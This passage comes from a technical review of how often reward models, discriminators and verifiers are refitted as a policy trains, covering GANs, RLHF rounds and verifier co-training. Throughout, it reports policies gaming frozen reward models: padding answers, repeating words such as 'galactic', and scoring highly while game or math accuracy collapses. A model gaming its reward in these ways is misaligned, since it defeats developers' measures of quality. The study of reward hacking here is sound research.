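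Miyato and colleagues argued that weight normalisation pushes a discriminator to rely on a few features, so the generator learns to match the data on those features alone. If so, extra updates make the discriminator better at applying a poor criterion. More frequent refits can only bring a detector closer to the best its design allows, so they do not help if that best detector is still a poor guide.

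Extra discriminator updates also take time that could be spent training the generator. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, the best setting for spectral normalisation used one discriminator update per generator update. Doubling the usual number of generator updates improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 53.1 to 47.5. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images as represented by a pretrained classifier, and lower is better. The doubled run still finished sooner than the standard run of a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, which scored 55.1. Part of the time saved came from avoiding the penalty, which is slow to compute, rather than from making fewer discriminator updates. *Self-Attention Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) applied spectral normalisation to the generator as well, and reported that this made it possible to use fewer discriminator updates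 per generator update.

For BigGAN, Brock and colleagues found that two discriminator steps per generator step worked best. Their models eventually collapsed, and image quality fell from its peak to its lowest value within a few hundred iterations. To find out why, they went back to checkpoints from 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a collapse, changed one setting and resumed training.

Freezing the discriminator made the generator collapse immediately, and the discriminator's loss rose from its normal range of 0–3 to above 300. Lowering the discriminator's learning rate also caused immediate collapse. When the generator was frozen instead, the discriminator remained stable and its loss slowly approached zero. These experiments started from checkpoints already close to failure, so a discriminator frozen earlier might last longer. Even so, the result shows that a frozen detector may fail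 quickly when the policy can follow its gradient directly.

Taking more discriminator steps per generator update either made no difference or delayed the collapse while nearly halting the generator's progress. Lowering the generator's learning rate had the same drawback, though in some cases it delayed the collapse by more than 100,000 iterations. Brock and colleagues conclude that the discriminator has to keep up with the generator, but that favouring the discriminator does not guarantee stability.

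The discriminator had memorised its training photographs. It classified more than 98% of them as real, but only 50–55% of photographs it had not seen, which is no better than guessing. The generator trained against it still produced the best images of the time on the standard benchmarks, and comparisons with the nearest training photographs suggested that the generator had not memorised them. A detector can thus be useful at every training step even if it cannot reliably recognise real photographs that it was not trained on.

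A strong penalty on the discriminator's slope stopped the collapses and made training stable, but it cut the Inception Score, another automatic measure of image quality, by 45%. The weakest penalty that prevented sudden collapse cut it by 20%. Brock and colleagues got better images by letting the model collapse late in training and keeping an earlier checkpoint. More reference data may also help, since models they trained on 292 million images stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of iterations without heavy constraints.

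### Two learning rates instead of extra steps

A discriminator can also keep up by taking larger steps. In a simplified model, suppose each generator update moves the best discriminator setting by one unit, always in the same direction, and each discriminator update closes 5% of the remaining gap. With one discriminator update per generator update, the gap settles at 19 units. With five, it settles at about 3.4. With one update at five times the learning rate, which closes 25% of the gap, it settles at 3. Halving the generator's learning rate would halve the gap in all three cases.

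A single larger step can replace several steps only when the steps are small. If each update closes 50% of the gap, five updates close 97% of it. One step five times as large would end up on the other side, one and a half times as far away as it started. Its direction is also noisier because it relies on one batch of images, while five steps would average over five batches.

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) gives a convergence proof for GAN training in which each network has its own learning rate, b(n) for the discriminator and a(n) for the generator at step n. Training converges to a local Nash equilibrium, a point at which neither network can lower its own loss by a small change to its weights.

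The proof needs several conditions:

- The gradients must change smoothly with the weights. Networks that use the common ReLU activation fail this condition.
- Both learning rates must shrink, slowly enough that their sums are infinite but fast enough that the sums of their squares are finite.
- The ratio a(n)/b(n) must approach zero.
- The noise in the gradients must average to zero and have limited variance, and the weights must stay bounded.
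- For any fixed generator, the discriminator must settle at a local optimum that moves smoothly as the generator changes. The generator must in turn settle when it trains against that optimum.

For example, a discriminator learning rate of b(n) = n^(−0.6) and a generator learning rate of a(n) = n^(−0.9) satisfy the requirements. The generator's rate is about 0.13 times the discriminator's after a thousand steps and 0.016 times after a million. The generator eventually changes so slowly that it is almost stationary relative to the discriminator, so one discriminator step can replace many. When the two networks learn at comparable rates, theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to a possibly very large region around the solution.

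In practice, GAN training departs from these conditions. BigGAN, for example, used constant learning rates, with the discriminator's four times the generator's, and took two discriminator steps per generator step. The theorem also concerns stability and doesn't guarantee good images, since a local equilibrium can be a poor one.

Heusel and colleagues took a Wasserstein GAN with a gradient penalty, cut its discriminator updates from five to one per generator update, and set the discriminator's learning rate at three times the generator's. On CIFAR-10, the FID was 24.8 after 700 minutes, against 29.3 after 800 minutes for the original schedule. On photographs of bedrooms it was 9.5 against 20.5, again in slightly less time. A language model that had used ten discriminator updates also did slightly better with one. Each generator step took less computation, so more steps fit into the same time,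 which may account for some of the gain.

Other results fit the theory less well. For DCGAN, the best learning rate for the generator was between 5 and 50 times the discriminator's, the reverse of what the rule seems to recommend, yet the FID on photographs of celebrities still improved from 21.4 to 12.5. Heusel and colleagues reply that a learning rate does not measure how much one network disturbs the other, so a generator with the higher rate may still disturb its discriminator very little. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it means that developers can't use the theorem to choose learning rates. The experiments mainly support tuning the two rates separately.

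A small artificial problem gives some support to the direction of the rule. Heusel and colleagues searched for the saddle point of (1 + x²)(100 − y²), with x as the generator and y as the discriminator. Equal learning rates of 0.01 diverged, and equal rates of 0.001 converged slowly. The search was fastest when y learned 100 times as fast as x. Reversing the two rates still worked, but took longer.

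### Diffusion distillation

Diffusion models are slow because they produce an image through many small denoising steps. Distillation trains a faster generator to imitate a diffusion model in one or a few steps. Some distillation methods need an auxiliary network that tracks the generator, and the GAN objective shows why. As Miyato and colleagues note, the slope of the best discriminator's raw score at an image is the slope of log p_ref minus the slope of log p_gen. The frozen diffusion model can supply the slope of log p_ref because the reference distribution stays the same. The slope of log p_gen changes with every generator update, so the auxiliary network has to keep relearning it from new outputs.

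A one-dimensional example shows what happens when the auxiliary network falls behind the generator. Suppose the reference data follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the generator's outputs follow one of the same width centred on m. The difference between the two slopes is −m everywhere, so it pushes the generator towards 0 and shrinks as the generator gets closer. If the generator has reached 0 but the auxiliary network still describes it as centred on 2, the push is −2, which moves the generator away from the data it already matched. Once the network catches up, the push reverses. The same lag in an ordinary discriminator can make a GAN oscillate.

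### Free labels and costly ones

Developers who oversee language models can calculate a detector's lag in the same way, but they can seldom use the update ratios from GANs. With the default batch size of 64 and five critic updates per generator update, a Wasserstein GAN labels 320 generated images for every generator update, or 32 million over a run of 100,000 generator updates. These labels are free and exact because they record only where each image came from. Adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to behave like a demonstrator, has the same advantage. The honesty and quality of an answer don't depend on where it came from, so someone has to judge them. At one minute per answer, 32 million judgements would take more than 500,000 hours.

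Each discriminator update in a GAN takes another gradient step and also brings in new labelled outputs, but when labels are scarce, a developer may only be able to do the first. A developer with 5,000 judgements can take as many gradient steps on them as the computer allows, but the detector may memorise them. BigGAN's discriminator memorised a reference set of over a million photographs, and a detector with a few thousand labels could do so much sooner. A developer short of labels can often reduce lag more easily by slowing the policy than by refitting more often, because slowing the policy needs no new labels, although the policy then takes longer to improve.

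Label errors also change what the discriminator learns to output. If a random tenth of a GAN's labels were wrong, the best discriminator would output 0.1 + 0.8D, where D is the best output with correct labels. The scores would span a narrower range but rank the images in the same order. People's errors in labeling honesty are unlikely to be random, so they can change the ranking too.

The two uses also differ in whether the detector is needed after training. A GAN has succeeded when the best possible discriminator outputs 0.5 for every input, and the developer can then discard the discriminator. A developer who trains a policy to be honest usually wants the detector to keep recognising dishonest answers after deployment, including kinds that training has made rare.

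## Reward models retrained in rounds

Developers of language models usually refit their reward models in rounds because human labels are expensive. In each round, the developer samples pairs of answers from the current policy, asks judges which of each pair is better, retrains the reward model on their choices, and optimises the policy against the new reward model. The reward model stays frozen during this optimisation, which can last thousands of policy updates.

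In principle, a developer could update the policy after every comparison. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) explains that working in large batches is more practical because updating a large language model is expensive.

The developer also has to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. They can train the new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far or only on the latest ones. They can continue training the policy from where it stopped or go back to an earlier checkpoint.

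### Early experiments with games and robots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. A judge compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips, and a reward model learned to predict the judge's choices. While the policy trained, the judge compared clips of its recent behaviour and the reward model kept learning from all the comparisons so far.

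To test whether the timing of the labels mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran a version that collected every comparison at the start of training. Instead of a human judge, a program compared the clips using the true score, and it supplied 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. These policies did poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. They explain that the policy moved on to situations that the early clips did not show, so the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The early clips came from an untrained policy acting at random. A language model can already write passable answers when labeling begins, so its early labels may stay useful for longer.

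In the standard version, they requested labels at a rate inversely proportional to the number of training steps so far. On this schedule, steps 1 million to 2 million would get as many labels as steps 10 million to 20 million. This gave them a reasonable reward model early and let it adapt later. They also chose reinforcement learning algorithms that cope well with a changing reward. For the robots, they adjusted a setting that encourages exploration, because a policy that has stopped exploring may not respond when the reward changes.

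A reward model from a successful run can still fail if it is frozen and a new policy is trained against it. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested this on nine games in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new policy against it from scratch. The new policy did not do significantly better in any game than policies trained alongside a changing reward model. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where its predicted reward rose sharply while its game score plummeted.

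The frozen reward model had been trained on up to 6,800 comparisons, which covered one policy's progress from beginner to expert. The new policy presumably developed differently and found behavior they did not cover. When the reward model kept learning, a judge could mark down such behavior as soon as it became common. The score still sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. But Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model.

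### Weekly and per-round schedules in industry

Anthropic and Meta both retrained the reward models for their chat models in rounds. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes these rounds as typically weekly, with crowdworkers talking to the newest models and comparing their answers.

Anthropic also ran a controlled test with real people. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), by Bai, Jones and colleagues, compares two policies with 52 billion parameters, each trained against a different reward model. The first reward model learned only from comparisons of early models' answers. The second learned from the same number of comparisons, about 15,000 each from the early models, from answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and from models in the weekly rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred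 the policy trained against the second reward model.

The datasets were the same size, so the gain did not come from extra labels. But Bai and colleagues ran each version only once, and the two runs used different training prompts because each took its prompts largely from its own comparisons. Both reward models stayed frozen while the policies trained, so the result supports labelling newer answers but does not show how often to do it.

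Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches for Llama 2 and trained five successive versions of the chat model. *Llama 2* (2023) explains that comparisons of the latest model's answers keep the reward model accurate for that model. For the later versions, Meta used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A PPO run lasted 200 to 400 iterations of 512 answers each, so a frozen reward model scored roughly 100,000 to 200,000 answers per run. Each iteration took about 330 seconds for the largest model, so a run took about 18 to 37 hours. The weekly schedule therefore probably depended more on the supply of human comparisons than on computing time.

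Meta's results also show that a reward model agrees with people less often when two answers are close in quality, as they may be in later rounds. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with human raters on 80.7% of the pairs where they judged one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of the pairs they considered nearly equal.

A policy can also lose abilities between rounds. For the first versions of Llama 2, Meta sampled several answers to each prompt from the previous version, kept the one that the reward model scored highest, and fine-tuned the next version on the selected answers. Version 3 was trained only on version 2's answers and became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best answers from all earlier versions. *Llama 2* reports that this improved performance considerably but gives no figures.

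Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at each round, but trained the policy on only the most recent batches. It trained the policy with direct preference optimisation, which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. Annotators also wrote more complex prompts as the model improved, so each refit had to cover new kinds of prompts as well as new kinds of answers.

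### Four rounds under controlled conditions

Meta changed its models, prompts and labels together from round to round, so its experience can't show which choices mattered. Wolf and colleagues varied the choices separately, using much smaller models. Their policy had 410 million parameters and had already been trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Most of their reward models had 70 million parameters and some had 160 million. A model with 7 billion parameters replaced human judges and provided the gold score.

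Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds. In each round, the policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model on these choices, starting from the same initial weights each time, and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They measured both scores every 300 steps on 2,000 other instructions. They repeated each setting with eight random seeds, except for one that they had the resources to run only four times.

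With each round, the reward model's score tracked the gold score more closely, and the policy reached a higher gold score at a given KL divergence. The improvements became small after about three rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences if the policy had restarted from its supervised checkpoint each round. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setting.

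Average scores can hide errors on the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on training, so Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores. They rescaled both to the same mean and variance and computed the maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The discrepancy was low while the policy's answers resembled those in the reward model's training data. At high KL divergence it rose again in every round, most steeply in the first. Each refit extended the range over which the reward model was accurate, but training could still take the policy outside that range.

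The maximum mean discrepancy can miss failures because it compares the two sets of scores without matching them answer by answer. If the gold scores were spread symmetrically around their mean, a reward model that ranked the answers in exactly reverse order would have a discrepancy of zero. The average gold score would reveal that failure, so the two measures are best read together.

These policies may also have moved further from their starting point than a commercial policy would. Wolf and colleagues set the weight of the KL penalty to 0.0001, while Meta used 0.005 for its larger Llama 2 models and 0.01 for its smaller ones. The weights aren't strictly comparable, because the reward models score on different scales, but Meta also stopped runs early based on results on held-out prompts. If a developer keeps the policy close to its starting point, the gap may never reopen.

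### Pooling comparisons from earlier rounds

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the reward model's training data: the latest 1,000 comparisons, a sample of 1,000 from all rounds so far, and all comparisons so far. All three gave much better results in the fourth round than in the first. Using all comparisons worked best, particularly between 50 and 200 nats, and the advantage was visible by the second round.

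When the reward model was trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons each round, the policy still did much better in the fourth round than in the first, so newer labels help even when there are no more of them. Pooling probably helps mostly because it provides more data. The pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, and a mixed sample of 1,000 did only slightly better than the latest 1,000.

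Wolf and colleagues did not try labelling 4,000 pairs from the starting policy at the outset, so it's unclear how much of the pooled gain requires several rounds of labelling. The first reward model may also have been unusually weak, which would make the later rounds look more valuable. It had only half the roughly 2,000 comparisons that reward models needed to do clearly better than chance in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though those experiments used different models and data.

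Pooling makes each refit take more computation, because the training set grows with every round. Wolf and colleagues therefore tested combining the reward models from different rounds instead of their data, by averaging the models' scores, averaging their weights, or taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores or the weights did about as well as using only the newest reward model. With 160-million-parameter models, the average score and the lowest score had both come close to pooling's results by the fourth round. These two methods require running every reward model on every answer while the policy trains.

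### Restarting or continuing the policy

After a refit, a developer can continue training the current policy or restart from the supervised checkpoint. Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise that moves the starting point part of the way towards the latest policy:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × latest policy.

The calculation applies to the networks' weights. Setting η to 1 amounts to continuing, and setting it to 0 amounts to restarting.

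Restarting the policy was the most reliable approach. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Restarted policies improved every round, even though the method of choosing comparisons was the same. The compromise improved steadily on average, and more so with the larger reward model, but the runs that had overoptimised most severely did not recover.

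Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which affects both the labels and the training. Suppose a policy has learned to pad 99.9% of its answers. Only about two of 1,000 new pairs will contain an unpadded answer, so judges can almost never show that they prefer unpadded answers. Old comparisons might still teach the reward model to penalise padding, but the policy has to produce an unpadded answer before training can reward it. With batches of 256 answers, that would happen about once every four batches.

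This finding limits the use of Gao and colleagues' formula for several refits, which assumes that the policy continues from one reward model to the next. Under the restart schedule, the policy instead starts over each round, and the new reward model is trained on comparisons from earlier rounds, including those that exposed the faults of overoptimised policies.

Restarting and continuing both use 6,000 PPO steps per round, so they take the same amount of computation. However, a restarted policy gets only one round of optimisation, while a continuing policy accumulates 24,000 steps over four rounds. Wolf and colleagues regard this as the main drawback of restarting, and suggest that the compromise might catch up with restarting if it had more rounds. Stopping each round before the policy overoptimises would also make continuing safer.

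Even with restarts, the process may not settle on a stable reward model. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the policy, which violates the sensitivity condition in Perdomo and colleagues' convergence proof.

### Updating after every 64 choices

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared refresh schedules on larger models at Google DeepMind. The policy and the reward models each had about 9 billion parameters. A much larger reward model, built from Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices, simulated the judges. The experiments used 200,000 training prompts in batches of 64, with one choice per prompt.

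| Method | Reward model updates | Answers that judges compare |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | One fit | Random pairs from the starting policy |
| Periodic | A new fit every 400 batches | Random pairs from the previous period's policy |
| Online | An update after every batch | Random pairs from the current policy |
| Online with exploration | An update after every batch | Pairs from the current policy that the reward model is least sure about |

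Asghari and colleagues measured the win rate, which is the average probability that the simulated judge prefers the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's, on 1,000 unseen prompts. A win rate of 0.5 is a tie. They plot the results as curves and give no separate numbers for each schedule. The periodic and online methods all did much better than the offline one, and online training with exploration did best. With fewer than 20,000 choices, it matched the win rate offline training reached with 200,000.

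That tenfold saving came from the full algorithm, so it doesn't measure the effect of refitting more often. *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the results, notes that periodic training and plain online training both helped but did not match the full algorithm. The periodic method doesn't refit its reward model until the end of its first period, which lasts 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, so at 20,000 choices it was still identical to offline training.

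Comparing the offline and periodic methods gives the clearest evidence about fresh sampling. At the end of a run, both methods fit a reward model from the same initial weights on the same number of choices, then train the policy from the same starting point. But most of the periodic method's choices compare answers from policies that have already improved, so its advantage must come mainly from those newer answers. This agrees with Anthropic's test on real people.

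Asghari and colleagues state that the advantage grows as the period gets shorter, but they report using only one period, 400 batches. Shorter periods require much more computation, because every refit starts from scratch and uses all the choices so far. Over eight periods, the reward models process 36 periods' worth of data, 4.5 times as much as a single fit on everything. Refitting after each of 3,125 batches would process more than 1,500 times as much data as a single fit.

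The online method avoids this with warm starts. The reward model and the policy both continue from their current weights, so each choice enters the reward model's training only once. The online policy also writes 16 answers to each prompt and learns partly from the ones that the reward model scores highest and lowest, whereas the periodic policy learns from random pairs. The online method also adds what Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. No experiment varies only the update frequency, so the difference between the two curves cannot show the effect of frequency alone.

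### The affirmative nudge

Without the nudge, online training improved the policy at first, but then the win rate collapsed. Lowering the learning rate delayed the collapse, and keeping an earlier checkpoint avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

The nudge is a small positive number added to the signal the policy learns from. Each answer in a pair gets a signal equal to the reward model's probability that it will win, minus one half. If the first answer has a 70% probability of winning, the signals are 0.2 and −0.2, so training makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. An illustrative nudge of 0.05 changes the signals to 0.25 and −0.15. These add up to more than zero, so training slightly favours the answers the policy already tends to write.

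Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but do not explain why. Without it, the policy collapsed even though its reward model learned from fresh choices after every batch. Changing the policy's update rule prevented the collapse, so a stale reward model was probably not the main cause. A developer who saw the gold score fall in a run like this might refit more often, but that would be unlikely to help.

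Continuing the policy worked well here, although it was the worst option in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. The shorter interval between reward model updates may explain much of the difference. The DeepMind policy takes two gradient steps between updates, compared with 6,000 PPO steps in each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds, so it has far less time to exploit any one version of the reward model. The nudge and the much larger reward model may also have helped, and neither study separates these effects.

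### Choosing which answers to label

The full algorithm also chooses which answers the judge compares. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which separately predicts the judge's choice. Sixteen answers to a prompt form 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm submits the pair on which the predictions vary most. In an example from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, the question is whether a remark about water intake is positive or negative. A choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach the reward model almost nothing, so the algorithm picks a pair in which one answer is "positive" and the other is "Neutral."

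Earlier experiments with the idea were less encouraging. Christiano and colleagues found that choosing clips on which three reward models disagreed made performance worse on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues went back to choosing clips at random, because measuring disagreement brought no improvement and slowed the reward model's updates. The DeepMind results suggest that the method can work well for language models, at least with many more predictors and a simulated judge.

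Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their full algorithm would match a billion with offline training. They fit the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to each method's win rates, where n is the number of choices and a and b are constants, and extend both curves. This thousandfold saving is an extrapolation, unlike the tenfold saving, which they measured. The experiments stopped at 200,000 choices, so the projection relies on the offline curve holding at 5,000 times that number.

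### Simulated and human judges

Wolf and colleagues simulate the human judges, as do Asghari and colleagues. Like Gao and colleagues, both groups use the same model to supply the labels and measure the final result, so neither study can show the effect of mistaken labels. Human labels can also be less useful than simulated ones for other reasons. Ibarz and colleagues found that human feedback gave clearly worse results than simulated feedback in three of their nine games. In some cases, people had favoured clips in which the policy moved in a promising direction, hoping to encourage useful exploration, and the policy got stuck repeating those moves.

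A simulated judge also answers immediately. With human judges, a developer who updates the reward model after every 64 choices must either pause the policy until all 64 arrive or keep training it against a slightly older reward model. Christiano and colleagues kept training while contractors worked at uneven speeds. They suspected that the uneven pace sometimes concentrated the labels on a narrow range of the policy's behavior, which may be one reason a set of human labels was often only as useful as a simulated set 40% smaller.

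## Reward models updated at every training step

A developer can update a reward model at every training step, without waiting for human judges, if a program or another model supplies the labels. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. When one model learns to imitate another, no separate labeling is needed, as in a GAN.

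Many developers use a program that checks answers as the only source of reward. A reward model may still be worth training because it can recognise correct answers that the program marks as wrong, or score parts of an answer in addition to the whole.

### The order of updates within a step

Both networks learn from the same batch of answers, the policy from the reward model's scores and the reward model from the program's labels. If the reward model scores a batch before learning from it, the scores are always one update old. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested whether this lag matters in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*. In one version of their method, PRIME, they updated the reward model and then scored the same answers again. The new scores were more accurate, but the policy earned about the same training reward either way. Some of the extra accuracy may have arisen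 because the reward model had just been trained on the labels for those answers. By default, PRIME scores each batch once, before the reward model's update.

### Labelled pairs from a rule

Cooper, a method by Hong and colleagues, uses a program called Math-Verify as its rule for checking answers. They tested Math-Verify on 1,098 answers to mathematical problems, half of them correct. It accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct (96% precision), but it missed 204 of the 549 correct answers (37%). These made up 28% of the 738 answers it rejected, so using its rejections as negative examples would teach a reward model to penalise many correct answers.

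Cooper therefore takes only its correct examples from the program. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each question.
2. The reward model reads the question, the known solution and each answer, and gives the answer a score between 0 and 1.
3. The algorithm picks one answer at random from those that the rule accepts.
4. An assistant model rewrites that answer so that the reasoning ends in a wrong result. If the rule doesn't reject the new version, the assistant tries again.
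5. The optimiser updates the policy using the scores.
6. The optimiser updates the reward model so that it scores the correct answer above the rewritten one.

If the algorithm can't make a valid pair for a question, the reward model skips that question. The assistant is a copy of the original policy, so it adds no knowledge from a stronger model. The 1.5-billion-parameter reward model starts out trained on 58,700 answers that Math-Verify and a second language model had labelled the same way.

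Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 10,000 problems with three different rewards. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Rule as the reward | Frozen reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.10 | 76.44 | 30.78 | 77.02 |
| SVAMP | 84.60 | 87.26 | 72.04 | 87.65 |
| MATH500 | 54.63 | 57.55 | 29.70 | 58.05 |
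| OlympiadBench | 20.17 | 23.33 | 1.43 | 23.22 |
| Math Odyssey | 39.33 | 42.83 | 11.89 | 44.17 |

With the frozen reward model, accuracy on MATH500 rose to about 58%, then began to collapse around step 120 as the training reward jumped to nearly 1.0, the maximum. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5. Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.91% for the frozen run, but its five scores average 29.17%, so the damage was worse than they reported. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model followed the same pattern, finishing at 20.70% on MATH500 with the frozen reward model and 34.88% with Cooper.

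Updating the reward model clearly prevented the collapse, but Cooper improved little on the rule, which scored only half a point lower on MATH500 and slightly higher on OlympiadBench. The rule also needs no reward model or assistant. Cooper would be more useful on problems where correct answers come in many formats, because the rule would miss more of them.

The rule's precision also depends on how often the policy is right. If only one answer in ten were correct and the rule kept the same error rates, more than a quarter of the answers it accepted would be wrong. On the hardest problems, Cooper would then be training the reward model partly on wrong answers the rule had accepted.

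It isn't clear why Cooper's updates work. The frozen reward model failed because the policy found answers that scored highly without being correct. Cooper never labels those answers as wrong, because its negative examples are correct solutions whose endings were made wrong. The updates may make the reward model give more weight to the final result, which would close many loopholes at once. They may instead change the scores so often that the policy can't settle on one loophole. Hong and colleagues don't test these explanations against each other.

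The design also suggests that Cooper can prevent a collapse more easily than reverse one. Each pair starts from a correct answer by the current policy, so a policy that had stopped writing correct answers would produce no pairs for the reward model to learn from.

### Discriminators that learn from each batch

Chi and colleagues' generative adversarial distillation trains a discriminator to score the teacher's answer to each prompt above the student policy's eight latest answers, including any that are padded.

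Chi and colleagues compared this schedule with a frozen discriminator. They first trained a student to copy answers from GPT-5-Chat, the teacher, for one pass over the data. They then froze the student while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and used that discriminator as a fixed reward. After about 300 steps of training against it, the student wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens. The teacher's answers to a similar set of prompts averaged 329 tokens.

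The student trained with an updated discriminator showed no such failure. Chi and colleagues describe it as stable over thousands of steps. The run lasted about 2,400 steps, but the first third was a warm-up in which the student copied the teacher's answers, so the student trained against the discriminator for about 1,600.

Even with updates, the 7-billion-parameter student's answers grew from an average of 345 tokens to 414, moving further from the teacher's length. Chi and colleagues also chose which checkpoint to evaluate partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length, so their final scores can't show how well the discriminator controls length on its own.

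Updating the discriminator at every step didn't make up for skipping its warm-up. Without the warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test, compared with 50.8 for the full method and 49.2 for simply copying the teacher's answers. Chi and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance between the two networks, which left the discriminator unable to give useful feedback. Pairing the 3-billion-parameter student with a larger, 7-billion-parameter discriminator also lowered its score, from 48.9 to 47.8.

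### Scores for each token from a single verdict

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which shows the policy where its reasoning went wrong. Refitting one normally requires a label for every step of every new solution. In a 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues warn that a policy can badly exploit these models during reinforcement learning, perhaps because they have too few step labels.

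PRIME refits its process reward model using only a program's verdict on the finished answer. The reward model is an ordinary language model, and it scores each token by comparing its own prediction with that of a frozen reference model:

token score = β × log(probability under the reward model / probability under the reference model).

Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05, so a token with probability 0.4 under the reward model and 0.2 under the reference model scores about 0.035. A logistic function converts the sum of the token scores into an estimated probability that the answer is correct. Sixty such tokens, with all others scoring zero, would give about 89%. Training adjusts the reward model so that this estimate matches the program's verdict.

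The policy, the reward model and the reference model all start as the same network, so at first every token scores zero. The reward model then learns entirely from the policy's answers. Cui and colleagues compared it with a reward model trained beforehand on 500,000 extra answers from other language models. The one without the extra training gave much better results. They suspect that starting from the same network as the policy reduces the mismatch between the reward model's training data and the answers it scores.

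PRIME also tested the prepared reward model with and without updates. The frozen version distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones well at first, but its accuracy fell gradually as the policy changed. This decline was milder than Cooper's collapse, probably in part because PRIME also adds the program's verdict to the reward, so a policy that wrote high-scoring wrong answers would still lose that part. The updated reward models became more accurate, and the policy trained with updates also did better.

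*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that this kind of reward model learns from verdicts on whole answers but then has to score partial ones. Updating the model more often can't correct this mismatch, because each new batch trains it on the same whole-answer task.

### Verifiers trained alongside the policy

An updated reward model trains for longer than a frozen one, and on newer answers. *V1* (2026) separates these two differences. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model both to write code and to judge which of two solutions is better. In one version, the model practised judging on solutions it had just written. In the other, it practised on solutions the original model had written before training began. Both versions kept learning to judge throughout the run, but the one with newer solutions did better on every benchmark. The model used its judgements to choose between solutions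 after training, not as a reward during it, so training did not push the solutions to fool the judge. The gain therefore came from keeping the judge's training up to date as the model's solutions changed.

A verifier can also fall behind simply because the policy improves at the task. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) trains a model without known solutions, using a verifier to help decide which answers to learn from. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult math competition, the policy solved 18.2% of problems on the first attempt when the verifier was updated and 9.8% when it was frozen. The frozen verifier could judge only as well as the original model, and it made more mistakes as the policy improved.

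*CoVerRL* (2026) trains a verifier without an answer key by treating the policy's most common answer to each problem as correct. These labels are often wrong, but the share of wrong answers the verifier caught still rose from about 22% to nearly 50%, while it continued to reject only about 5% of correct ones. Labels based on agreement are least reliable when the policy makes the same mistake repeatedly.

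Some critics write feedback instead of giving a score. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) trains such a critic together with an agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps. Revising an attempt with the critic's advice improved results more than trying again without advice, and the advantage was larger late in training. This is consistent with the critic keeping pace with the agent, but the comparison didn't include a frozen critic, so the advantage might have grown even if the critic had not been updated.

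The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and its evaluator can develop the same blind spots when they train together. The risk is greatest when the labels also come from the policy, as they do in *CoVerRL*. A program that runs code against tests also has flaws, but they stay the same as the policy changes.

### Tasks that no program can check

No program can check whether a short story is good or a counsellor's reply is helpful. For such tasks, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) keeps the reward model frozen and corrects its scores during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their scores, looks for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour, and can add one new penalty to a list. A smaller model checks every answer against the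 current list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5.

A model with 35 billion parameters was trained for 200 steps on each task. When only the frozen reward model was used, the score kept rising, but quality on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score at step 200 |
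|---|---|---|
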